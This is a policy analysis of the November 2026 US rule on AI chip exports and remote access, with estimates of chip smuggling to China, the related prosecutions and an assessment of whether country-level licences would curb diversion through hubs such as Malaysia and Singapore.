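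Law firms also differ in how they describe a data center with several Chinese customers. Wiley Rein refers to computing power provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". The difference matters if two unrelated Chinese customers each rent 500 H100s, because only their combined total exceeds the threshold. Until BIS clarifies whether to combine customers, it is safer for an operator to do so.

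**Indirect access.** The control covers both direct and indirect access, and it applies to computing power provided "to or for" a covered company. A license is therefore still required if a Malaysian data center rents chips to a reseller in Singapore and knows that the reseller passes the access on to a Chinese developer. The word "for" seems to cover a contractor that trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf.

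The control applies to advanced chips, to servers and other products that contain them, and to related software and technology. It does not apply to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used in AI chips, when a company sells it separately. Normally, a foreign-made product can fall outside the regulations if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. BIS set no minimum share for the new control, so a company cannot avoid it by building American chips into a foreign-made server.

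BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products, videos or posts that users of a shop or social media app see next. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption matters to companies such as ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, whose apps depend on recommendations. According to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), the exemption applies only if the customer uses the access exclusively for recommender systems, and it comes with reporting duties.

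This exemption will be difficult to check. The same H100s can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, and the building's owner may see only how much electricity they use. A data center operator that runs the customer's software itself could tell the difference, but one that only rents out servers would have to trust the customer or require monitoring.

BIS reviews applications for remote access case by case. It is stricter about sales, and generally presumes that it will refuse to let a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary buy the most powerful chips. One argument for the difference is that an operator who rents out chips keeps them and can cut off the service, whereas a buyer could move them to China. But if BIS grants remote access licenses freely, Chinese developers will be able to rent the chips they cannot buy, which the rule was supposed to prevent.

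### An example in Malaysia

Before November 2026, a Malaysian company building a data center in Johor could have bought 150 H100 servers, or 1,200 chips, without a license and rented all of them to a Chinese company.

Its supplier now needs a license because the chips are going to Malaysia, even if every customer is a Malaysian bank. If BIS grants the license, the company can rent 94 of the servers to a Chinese AI developer without a separate remote access license, unless the first license's conditions forbid it. Those servers contain 752 chips and provide about 11.9 million TPP.

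The developer then asks for one more server, which would raise its total to 760 chips and about 12.03 million TPP, above the threshold. The extra server is already in the building, so no chips cross a border and the supplier doesn't have to do anything. But the Malaysian company would be changing the use of its chips, so it needs a license from BIS before it agrees.

Installing the extra server in a second building would not help if the company runs both buildings as linked data centers. Having the developer's Singapore subsidiary as the customer would not help either, because the ultimate parent would still be in China. If the developer used all 95 servers only to recommend videos, the company could rely on the exemption and report the arrangement.

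The country requirement and the remote access control would apply to different operators as follows:

| Operator and location | H100s rented to a Chinese company | License because of the country? | License because of remote access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | 752 | Yes | No |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | 760 | Yes | Yes |
| American company in Malaysia | 752 | No, with reports | No |
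| American company in Malaysia | 760 | No, with reports | Yes |
| German company in Germany | 752 | No | No |
| German company in Germany | 760 | No | Yes |

BIS can ask about the customers of a local company in Malaysia before the chips arrive. It usually has no application to review for Germany, so it depends on the supplier and the data center to recognize when they need to file one.

### Data centers that already serve Chinese customers

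Many data centers signed their Chinese customers when BIS's published position was that renting was unregulated. Those that already provide more than 12 million TPP to such customers have 90 days from November 19, 2026, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue the service. Because the rule requires them to "obtain" the license, an application still pending on that date may not be enough.

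BIS says that data centers that miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions", which would make it harder for them to buy more chips. BIS may have chosen this penalty because its authority over existing services is less certain, since an operator that continues an old contract has not received new chips or changed the use of the ones it has. The threat would work well against a company that needs each new generation of chips, but less well against one content to keep renting out its old ones.

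In the rule, BIS also makes what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of these data centers' earlier deployments with Chinese remote users. Operators can cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions in their defense.

A similar dispute arose earlier in the year. After BIS stated on May 31 that the headquarters test had applied all along, Trump administration officials disputed that there had ever been a gap in the controls, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). In both cases, companies had to make large investments without knowing what BIS would later say the law had been.

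Qualifying chip shipments already in transit when the rule took effect had a shorter grace period of 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

### Chips from foreign designers

A third part of the rule covers companies that design chips and pay a factory in another country to make them. A Chinese designer could try to get powerful AI chips from one of these factories by ordering through a company elsewhere or by understating what the chips can do.

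An earlier BIS rule, the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, dealt with this by putting the burden of proof on the manufacturers. If a designer lacks "approved" or "authorized" status, the factory and the company that packages the chips must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data center chips. They can overcome the presumption in several ways, such as by showing that a chip falls below the relevant technical limits.

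The November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to do so if the designer is in a country with a license requirement for AI chips, a group that now includes the five new countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the location of the designer's ultimate parent's headquarters can also matter. A Singaporean start-up that has a chip made in Taiwan may therefore face more checks than it did in October, even if the chip is for a car or a phone. BIS wants to stop companies from using factories in third countries to get around the controls on finished chips, but here too part of the burden will fall on designers with no connection to China.

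### Who wrote the rule, and who might change it

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes its own regulations. But its press release said that the Treasury Department and the White House's National Security Council, which coordinates security policy, had written this one and directed BIS to issue it. BIS did not say why. Before the rule was published, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that Commerce was finishing it and that it might help the department answer its critics.

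The attribution surprised a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who said in Stan's report, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The White House may have wanted a stricter or faster rule than BIS was preparing, or BIS may have wanted to distance itself from the result. No public evidence supports either explanation. BIS staff still have to interpret the rule, answer exporters' questions and decide on applications.

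China objected immediately. Its Commerce Ministry warned on November 17 that it would take countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, but did not specify them, according to EconoTimes. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticized American export controls the same day.

Companies and foreign governments can comment until January 19, 2027, under docket number BIS-2026-0628. Morrison Foerster identifies the 12 million TPP threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers as key issues for industry to address. BIS could change either and still keep the control. But existing data centers need their licenses by February 17, 29 days after comments close, so many will have to apply before they know whether BIS will revise the terms.

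## How many chips reach China through other countries?

Smugglers had probably moved several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China by the end of 2025, though the evidence is thin and the true number could be much lower or higher. Chinese companies also use chips outside China, either by buying them through foreign subsidiaries or by renting them in other companies' data centers.

These routes call for different controls. Smuggling was illegal from the start, so the difficulty is finding out where chips go after the sale. The seller has to learn who ultimately owns the customer to stop a subsidiary from buying. Renting moves no chips, and it was generally legal until the November 2026 rule.

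### Estimates of smuggling

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, though the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The researchers modeled shell companies that buy small batches from resellers in third countries, and real cloud companies that act as fronts, buying in bulk and sending on some of the chips. They took likely numbers of fronts and order sizes from news reports, then ran many simulations with different values.

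CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, which is close to the model's result. But CNAS describes these data as patchy and probably unreliable. Several brokers may list the same servers, or advertise servers they don't have.

The most recent estimate is in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch, a research institute that tracks AI computing, measures smuggling in H100-equivalents, so that a B200 counts as a little more than two chips and an older A100 as about a third of one. It put the total through 2025 at 660,000, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Epoch also compared its results with those of CNAS and of Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk:

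| Estimate | Period | Chips: median (90% range) | H100-equivalents: median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

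Epoch estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025. Their total computing power grew faster, tripling, because smugglers had switched to newer chips. On this estimate, smuggled chips would account for about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's.

Epoch combined two methods to get its figure. One estimates how many chips leave the legitimate supply chain. Epoch collected the cases alleged in indictments and news reports, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced that number to allow for false allegations and failed shipments, and scaled it up to account for undiscovered cases, for a median of about 530,000.

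The other method starts with the gray market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch multiplied the likely number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by the likely sales of each (roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year), and added a share for buyers who import chips without a broker. The median estimate was about 700,000 chips.

The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumed that investigators and journalists had found between 10% and 80% of all smuggling, with a median of 25%. If 200,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged diversion really happened, the total would be 250,000 at 80% detection and 2 million at 10%. Epoch based its median partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which it puts at 25% and 33%, because catching one repeat offender can expose many earlier shipments. The median is a reasonable guess, but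 the detection rate for chips may well be lower, and the total higher, because BIS has to trace goods through foreign companies, while a tax authority can demand records from the taxpayer.

Two cases also make up about nine-tenths of the computing power on Epoch's list. One involves servers from the California company Supermicro, and the other involves chips imported by the Singapore company Megaspeed. Neither has gone to trial. If Megaspeed's missing chips were found in a warehouse, the list's total computing power would fall by about 40%.

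The estimates are also less independent than they seem, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch modeled the gray market in largely the same way as CNAS.

Customs records can help estimate smuggling even when no one is caught. In a September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Isabel Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling could explain the gap, because smugglers have more reason to mislabel servers when they leave Malaysia than when they arrive in China. Epoch's figures for the Supermicro case imply a price of about $31,000 a chip, so the gap of roughly $3 billion would represent about 100,000 chips. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but does not prove it, because trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons, such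 as goods passing through a third port on the way.

None of these estimates covers 2026. Smuggling grew in 2025 partly because the United States began requiring licenses in April for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China. According to Epoch, the Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of chips in the following three months. Smuggling may have slowed since, because BIS has become more willing to license the H200 for China and prosecutors have disrupted several networks.

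### US prosecutions

Prosecutors have documented far fewer chips than the models predict, but some of the people involved have admitted what they did. The main US cases of 2025 and 2026 are:

| Case | Route to China | Value | Chips | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers (March 2026, expanded in December) | Taiwan, then an unnamed Southeast Asian country | $2.5 billion bought, of which at least $510 million allegedly diverted within weeks | About 80,000 bought, by Epoch's estimate | One guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, two fugitives |
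| Operation Gatekeeper (December 2025) | From the United States to China, Hong Kong and other destinations | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | 1,776 believed to have reached China | One man and his company pleaded guilty, two men pleaded not guilty |
| ALX Solutions (2025) | Singapore and Malaysia | – | About 1,600 | Charged in 2025 |
| Janford Realtor (2025) | Malaysia and Thailand | – | 400 | Charged in 2025 |

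In the Supermicro case, prosecutors charged three people: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the company; a manager in its Taiwan office; and an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claimed to be their end user and sent many of them on to China. The defendants allegedly used false records and non-working replicas to get past inspections by the manufacturer and the Commerce Department.

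According to Fortune (2026), the buyer was already Supermicro's eleventh-largest customer in fiscal 2024, with purchases of $99.7 million. After BIS published the diffusion rule in January 2025, Liaw allegedly urged the buyer to speed up orders before May 13, two days before companies had to start complying. The $510 million in diverted servers left between late April and mid-May. If the allegations are true, the smugglers expected a license requirement to hinder them.

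The broker pleaded guilty in October (Freifeld, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, as the company noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

In Operation Gatekeeper, chips left directly from the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes how Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company exported or tried to export H100s and H200s under false shipping papers. More than $50 million of the funding came from China. Two other men allegedly helped a related scheme that bought chips by claiming they were for American customers or for countries that needed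 no license. Both have pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China. A license requirement for Malaysia or the UAE would not have stopped someone who hid what the goods were and shipped them to Hong Kong, where such exports have needed a license since 2022.

Singaporean authorities also arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million and charged them with fraud, according to CNAS. The servers were worth more than twice as much as the Gatekeeper shipments.

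### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is relevant to every route because US officials suspect it of smuggling, its ownership is hard to trace, and it rents out chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, reports that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

Bloomberg reported, as quoted by Epoch AI, that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia inspected the company's sites, it counted servers holding about 86,000, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. Those chips could have been in storage, in transit or at sites Nvidia did not visit, or Megaspeed could have resold them, lawfully or not. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

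On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman, as a defendant in the Supermicro case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that he conspired to send servers to China on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide who the orders were for, and that some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military. Shao is a fugitive. Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants.

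The indictment contains evidence that some suppliers already distrusted Megaspeed. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that the server maker put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in February 2025 and that Nvidia put it on a no-sell list that June. Prosecutors allege that Liaw got around the hold by asking the broker to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company.

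Megaspeed denies breaking the law. In December 2025 it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected the company over six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers (China Money Network, *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*, 2026). But the ministry said in November 2026 that it had never cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate, and that it was working with customs officials to find out whether the two companies had re-exported chips (AsiaOne, *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix*, 2026). Singapore is investigating Megaspeed for fraud and for misrepresentations to suppliers.

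Nvidia called the diversion claims "thoroughly investigated and debunked". That seems inconsistent with the no-sell list, although a supplier can stop selling to a customer without proof of smuggling. AP reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid affair, national security concerns* (2026) that Huang resigned as chief executive over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. He resigned days before BIS issued the November rule, and the board reinstated him within two weeks.

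Huang told congressional committees on December 1 that some Nvidia chips had reached China, according to a lawmaker's account in EconoTimes' *Meeks Says NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Acknowledged Chip Diversion to China* (2026). He said in a written statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any. Both statements can be true. Huang's defense is that Nvidia did not know, and a Republican senator has demanded Commerce Department letters that would show what the department had told the company, as Gioino reported in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026).

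Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A full count could establish what happened to the missing 50,000. Because replicas turned up in the Supermicro case, inspectors would have to switch the servers on and match the serial numbers of individual chips instead of counting boxes. Even if the census found every chip, it would not show who had been using them.

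### Purchases by foreign subsidiaries

A Chinese company can get chips without smuggling if its subsidiary in Malaysia can buy them openly. The headquarters test is meant to prevent such sales, but between May 2025 and May 2026 exporters could not be sure it still applied.

The diffusion rule had absorbed the test, so those who saw a gap could argue that BIS suspended the test when it stopped enforcing the rule. Malaysia and Singapore had no license requirement of their own, so a seller could conclude that BIS would no longer object to a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary there.

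In its guidance of May 31, 2026, BIS said that the test had applied all along. The written rules favored that reading. Both the 2023 rule and the diffusion rule required a license for such sales, and GAO had found less than three weeks earlier that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect. BIS had also warned companies in May 2025 about the use of American chips to train Chinese models, which would make little sense if it meant to let Chinese companies buy those chips abroad. But sellers could reply that BIS had publicly promised not to enforce the diffusion rule, then waited a year to explain which parts of it still applied.

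According to press reports, Chinese subsidiaries acquired hundreds of thousands of chips through the gap. If so, the gap may have supplied about as much computing power as all the smuggling Epoch estimated for 2025. The comparison depends heavily on which chips the subsidiaries bought. For example, 200,000 B200s would amount to about 455,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch's estimate of 480,000, while 200,000 H100s would be less than half that estimate.

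The smuggling estimates count only hardware that entered China, so they exclude these chips. The chips should be easier to find than smuggled ones, since a subsidiary that bought openly has invoices and a known data center. A large data center of this kind also appears to need a license under the remote access control to keep serving the subsidiary's Chinese parent.

### Rented chips

In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centers and take the finished models home. The Wall Street Journal reported the trip, and Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports, according to Fortune (2025). If the engineers were renting the chips, they may not have broken any US rule.

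Chinese customers could rent from a supply of about 9 million H100-equivalents, according to the analysis *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* It starts with the roughly 20 million sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud services leaves about 16 million, and subtracting the computing power set aside for leading American AI developers leaves about 9 million. Chinese customers would need to rent only 7% of those to match Epoch's estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

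Nobody outside the cloud companies can easily tell how much computing power Chinese customers rent. Customs records don't cover rentals, and a Chinese company may sign the contract through a foreign subsidiary. Applications under the remote access control should give BIS its first systematic information about large rentals, but BIS will still not see most customers below the control's threshold.

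The owner of rented chips can cut off a developer's access, but the developer loses little if it has already trained its model and taken the model home.

### Which countries appear in the evidence?

Public evidence of diversion is strongest for Malaysia, followed by Singapore. The order of the countries below them rests on a handful of cases.

| Rank | Country | Public evidence of diversion |
|---|---|---|
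| 1 | Malaysia | Gap of about $3 billion in trade records; Megaspeed's unexplained chips; shipments found by C4ADS; two smaller US cases |
| 2 | Singapore | Local fraud case over $390 million worth of servers; home of Megaspeed; one smaller US case |
| 3 | Vietnam and India | Shipments found by C4ADS |
| 4 | Thailand | One US case involving 400 older chips |
| 5 | Japan | Alleged use of a Japanese company to place an order |
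| – | Indonesia, Brazil and the Gulf states | None in these cases and studies |

C4ADS traced 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, about half a percent of the sales in the Supermicro case, but C4ADS believes its findings greatly understate the problem. The table leaves out Taiwan because the servers in the Supermicro case stopped there on the manufacturer's normal route, before the alleged diversion began.

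The ranking does not match BIS's list of five countries well. Malaysia and Singapore belong on any such list. The public case against Thailand is weak, and there is almost none against Indonesia or Brazil. India appears in the shipping data but is in group A:5, so most buyers there need no license.

Prosecutors have placed the buyer in the Supermicro case in Southeast Asia but have not named the country. Epoch AI believes that the buyer and Megaspeed are different companies. If the buyer was based in Thailand or Indonesia, that country would move close to the top of the ranking. BIS investigated the case and presumably knows which country it was, so its choice of countries may be better founded than public information suggests.

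The table also ranks countries by the amount of diversion found, which depends partly on how many chips they import. Malaysia has a large data center industry, so it could have the most smuggling even if only a small share of its chips were diverted. The share matters as much as the total when deciding whether to license sales to a country, but no public source gives it.

Detection bias could distort the ranking further, because researchers find smuggling where they look for it. C4ADS relied on Southeast Asian trade data, which could hardly have revealed a route through Dubai. Journalists have concentrated on Megaspeed and on Singapore's server dealers. Countries that investigate may also look worse than countries that don't. Malaysia and Singapore have stepped up their inquiries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, and each new case adds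 to the evidence against them. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that evasion is probably more common than people suspect, because smugglers combine tactics in ways that are hard to spot.

This makes the lack of Gulf cases hard to interpret. The Gulf states faced a license requirement three years before Malaysia and Singapore did, which gave smugglers good reason to use those two countries instead. The lack of cases may mean that licensing worked, that few chips went to the Gulf, or that nobody checked, so it is weak evidence about what will happen now that BIS has eased the rules for the UAE. Researchers could start by comparing Emirati and Saudi export records with Chinese import records, as Juniewicz did for Malaysia.

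## Would country-level licenses stop smuggling through trading hubs?

Country-level licenses would probably make smuggling through trading hubs slower, riskier and more expensive, but would not stop it. They work best against the largest schemes, in which one company buys thousands of servers and claims to use them all. They do less against smugglers who ship under false labels and never apply for a license.

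### What a license adds

Without a license requirement, BIS may learn of a sale only after the chips have been diverted. A manufacturer may not sell 1,000 servers to a new company in Johor if it knows they are bound for China, but it does not have to tell BIS about the order. Under a license requirement, it has to name the buyer and the final user before shipping. BIS can then ask who owns the buyer and who will rent the chips, attach conditions to the license, or refuse it.

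The application also leaves a record, so an inspector who visits a data center in Johor two years later can compare the servers there with the ones BIS licensed. BIS can also spot patterns that no single supplier would see, such as three companies ordering from different manufacturers for the same half-built data center.

A third argument is that country-level licenses would give the host government a reason to police its own trade. Smuggling through Malaysia used to do Malaysia very little harm. But if BIS becomes slower to approve sales to a country where chips keep disappearing, one smuggler can delay everyone else's orders. Malaysia has a lot of investment to protect. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts data center investment there at nearly $100 billion since 2021.

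### The July 2025 draft

Malaysia's behavior in 2025 offers some support for the third argument. In early July, Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule requiring licenses for AI chips going to Malaysia and Thailand. About ten days later, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit, with at least 30 days' notice, to export American high-performance AI chips or move them through the country. The draft rule was not the only pressure on Malaysia, which was also negotiating with Washington over tariffs. Still, the timing suggests that the threat of a license requirement can lead a country to tighten its own controls before BIS imposes one.

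BIS never issued the draft. The November 2026 rule covers the same two countries and adds Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil. Bloomberg reported that the draft would have let companies based in the United States and a few dozen partner countries keep shipping without a license for a few months. The November rule's exemption has no announced end date, but it covers only buyers with American headquarters or an American parent. BIS also has a stronger case than it had in July 2025, because prosecutors brought the Supermicro charges in March 2026.

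The incentive for host governments has also changed. A government threatened with a license requirement can act to avoid it, but Malaysia introduced its permit and got the requirement anyway. Other governments may conclude that they gain little by cooperating. To preserve the incentive, BIS would have to offer faster approvals or a way off the list.

### Would smugglers move to another country?

Smugglers can see which countries a list restricts least and route chips through them. Trade with Russia after 2022 is the best-known precedent. When the United States and its allies restricted exports to Russia, their direct sales collapsed, but their exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan soon rose sharply, and so did those countries' exports to Russia. Traders also sent restricted electronics through Turkey, the UAE and Hong Kong. Russia paid more and waited longer, but its weapons makers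 kept getting Western components.

Something similar may already have happened with AI chips, since most known smuggling cases involve Southeast Asia rather than the Gulf, where BIS has required licenses since 2023. But this pattern may only reflect where investigators have looked.

Smugglers can still move to countries such as India, Japan and the Philippines, where most companies can buy advanced chips without a license. BIS can add countries to its list, but if it does so only after smugglers move there, it will always be late and will slowly rebuild the worldwide requirement it has just rescinded. A worldwide requirement leaves smugglers no uncontrolled country to move to, which is the best argument for that part of the diffusion rule.

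However, AI servers should be harder to reroute than most of the goods that reached Russia. Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan are in a customs union with Russia, so goods cross those borders with few checks. Many of those goods were small, cheap components sold by thousands of distributors. An eight-chip AI server costs around $250,000 at the prices in the Supermicro case, and one company designs most of the chips. Smugglers also need a plausible buyer. An order for 5,000 servers does not stand out in Johor, but it would in a country with few large data centers. Rerouting would therefore probably replace only some of the smuggling that the licenses stopped.

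Smugglers might not even have to leave the five countries. The November rule exempts buyers with American headquarters, so a smuggler could open a head office in Texas and name its Malaysian branch as the buyer. The supplier would have to report the sale but would not need permission first. This is plausible because two defendants in Operation Gatekeeper allegedly obtained chips by claiming that they were for American customers. BIS could limit the exemption to American companies it has vetted, which would place little burden on the large cloud providers.

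The Russian case also offers some encouragement. In December 2023 the United States threatened to sanction foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Banks in Turkey, the UAE and China became more cautious, and some of the restricted trade slowed. The banks had far more to lose than the traders did. BIS's threats against governments that tolerate evasion rely on the same logic, since governments also have more to lose than the traders.

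### The cost to honest buyers

The November rule affected honest buyers within days. On November 26 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro then told buyers there that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt would be temporary. By early December, Thailand Business News' *Washington Chip Curbs Freeze Global Server Shipments* (2026) described a global freeze.

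The rule does not require a halt, since suppliers can apply for licenses. But Nvidia was under scrutiny over Megaspeed, and a company in that position has good reason to halt all supply while it works out which customers are safe. Legitimate buyers can therefore lose months even if BIS eventually approves every application.

The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warned that the burden falls mainly on companies without an American parent. But Narit Therdsteerasukdi, who heads Thailand's Board of Investment, said the rule was unlikely to hurt Thailand because it also covers the country's main regional competitors and because its largest digital investors are American companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, according to Bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026). That is reassuring for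 Thailand's investment figures, but it will not help a Thai company that wants to run its own data center. The Bank of Thailand also expects a limited effect, according to Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026).

Operators with Chinese owners or customers have the most to lose. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) estimates that between 32% and 63% of Southeast Asia's data center capacity has links to China. Even the lower figure means the new controls could affect a large part of the industry. However, a range that wide is a poor basis for policy, and a Chinese link is not evidence of smuggling.

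Defenders of licensing reply that most of the burden comes from delay and uncertainty, which BIS can reduce by publishing its review standard for the five countries, approving repeat buyers quickly and bringing back an exception for small orders. That exception would spare universities and start-ups, although shell companies could abuse it. Defenders also say that honest operators benefit from licensing. Narit argued that the extra reporting would make Thailand's industry more transparent and more credible to investors. That is plausible for a company whose suppliers have been wary of the whole region, but only if the company gets its licenses.

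### Would false paperwork get through?

A smuggler who lies to a manufacturer can tell the same lies to BIS in a license application. The defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly deceived government inspectors too. An official in Washington may also know less about a buyer in Penang than the manufacturer's salesperson does.

Claims about very large purchases are harder to fake, though. The buyer in that case allegedly said it was the end user of what Epoch AI estimates were about 80,000 chips. In eight-chip servers like those built with H100s, they would fill 10,000 servers and draw roughly 100 megawatts. A data center of that size needs a large building, a substation and a contract with the power company. Before the first shipment, BIS could have asked for the contract and looked at satellite images to check for such a site.

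This check does not work for small orders. Fifty servers need only about half a megawatt, which many ordinary data centers can spare. If twenty front companies each ordered fifty servers, every application could look reasonable, and to detect the scheme BIS would have to notice that the companies shared a director or an address. Licensing would push smugglers toward smaller orders and more front companies. That would raise their costs and give investigators more people to catch, but BIS would also have many more applications to read.

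False applications also create evidence, so prosecutors can charge someone for lying to BIS even if they can't prove where the chips ended up. The threat of prosecution deters people less when they are beyond the reach of American courts.

### Are company blacklists more precise?

The United States could put individual smugglers on the Entity List instead of restricting whole countries. This would avoid treating a Malaysian bank as a suspect because of what a server dealer did. In November 2026, Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and six affiliates in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

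A short list of names is also easy for a host government to act on. Malaysia ordered the operators of its 117 approved data center projects not to do any business with the seven companies, including hosting them or renting them computing power. Malaysian officials can enforce that order without working out the technical details of American export rules.

The Megaspeed case also shows how slow blacklisting can be. The US investigation began in 2024, according to a headline linked in Tham's *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (2026). Singapore's police and customs service opened their own in February 2025, and BIS officials inspected the company that June. Megaspeed was blacklisted at least 22 months after the US investigation began. By then it had imported at least 136,000 chips, and Johnson cites reports that its deals with Nvidia came to $12 billion.

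BIS cannot blacklist a company it has not yet identified, and registering a new one is cheap. Under a license requirement, the buyer has to satisfy BIS first. It is unclear whether BIS would have refused Megaspeed in 2023. The company was new, its ownership was hard to trace and its orders were huge, all of which should have prompted questions. But Megaspeed says that the later inspections found no illegal transfers, so an official reading its applications might have approved them.

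Licenses and blacklists work better together. BIS needs licenses for large orders from buyers it does not know, and blacklists for companies it has good reason to distrust. The cases so far suggest that smugglers are too numerous and change names too quickly for blacklists alone to be enough.

### What the hubs do themselves

Malaysia requires permits for chips leaving the country, which works only when exporters declare what they are shipping. The government cannot use these permits to find out which chips have come in. On December 1, 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, complained to parliament that "we don't even know who are importing these chips", The News International reported. He has asked the United States for a list of importers, which Malaysia would use to track shipments in a public registry.

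The request is reasonable, and it supports the case for licensing, because license applications and exporters' reports are the records Malaysia lacks. But US law generally keeps license information confidential unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. A public registry would also reveal to competitors and thieves who owns the most valuable servers in the country. BIS could instead share names privately with Malaysian customs officers. If it shares nothing, the US will be threatening to punish Malaysia for failing to find companies that only the US government can identify.

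Malaysia's other responses have been cooperative but limited. Johari told operators to comply with the American rules while seeking clarification from Washington (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). The government is reviewing past shipments for illegal re-exports with help from customs and enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026). Companies also need clearer guidance on getting a license, according to The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026).

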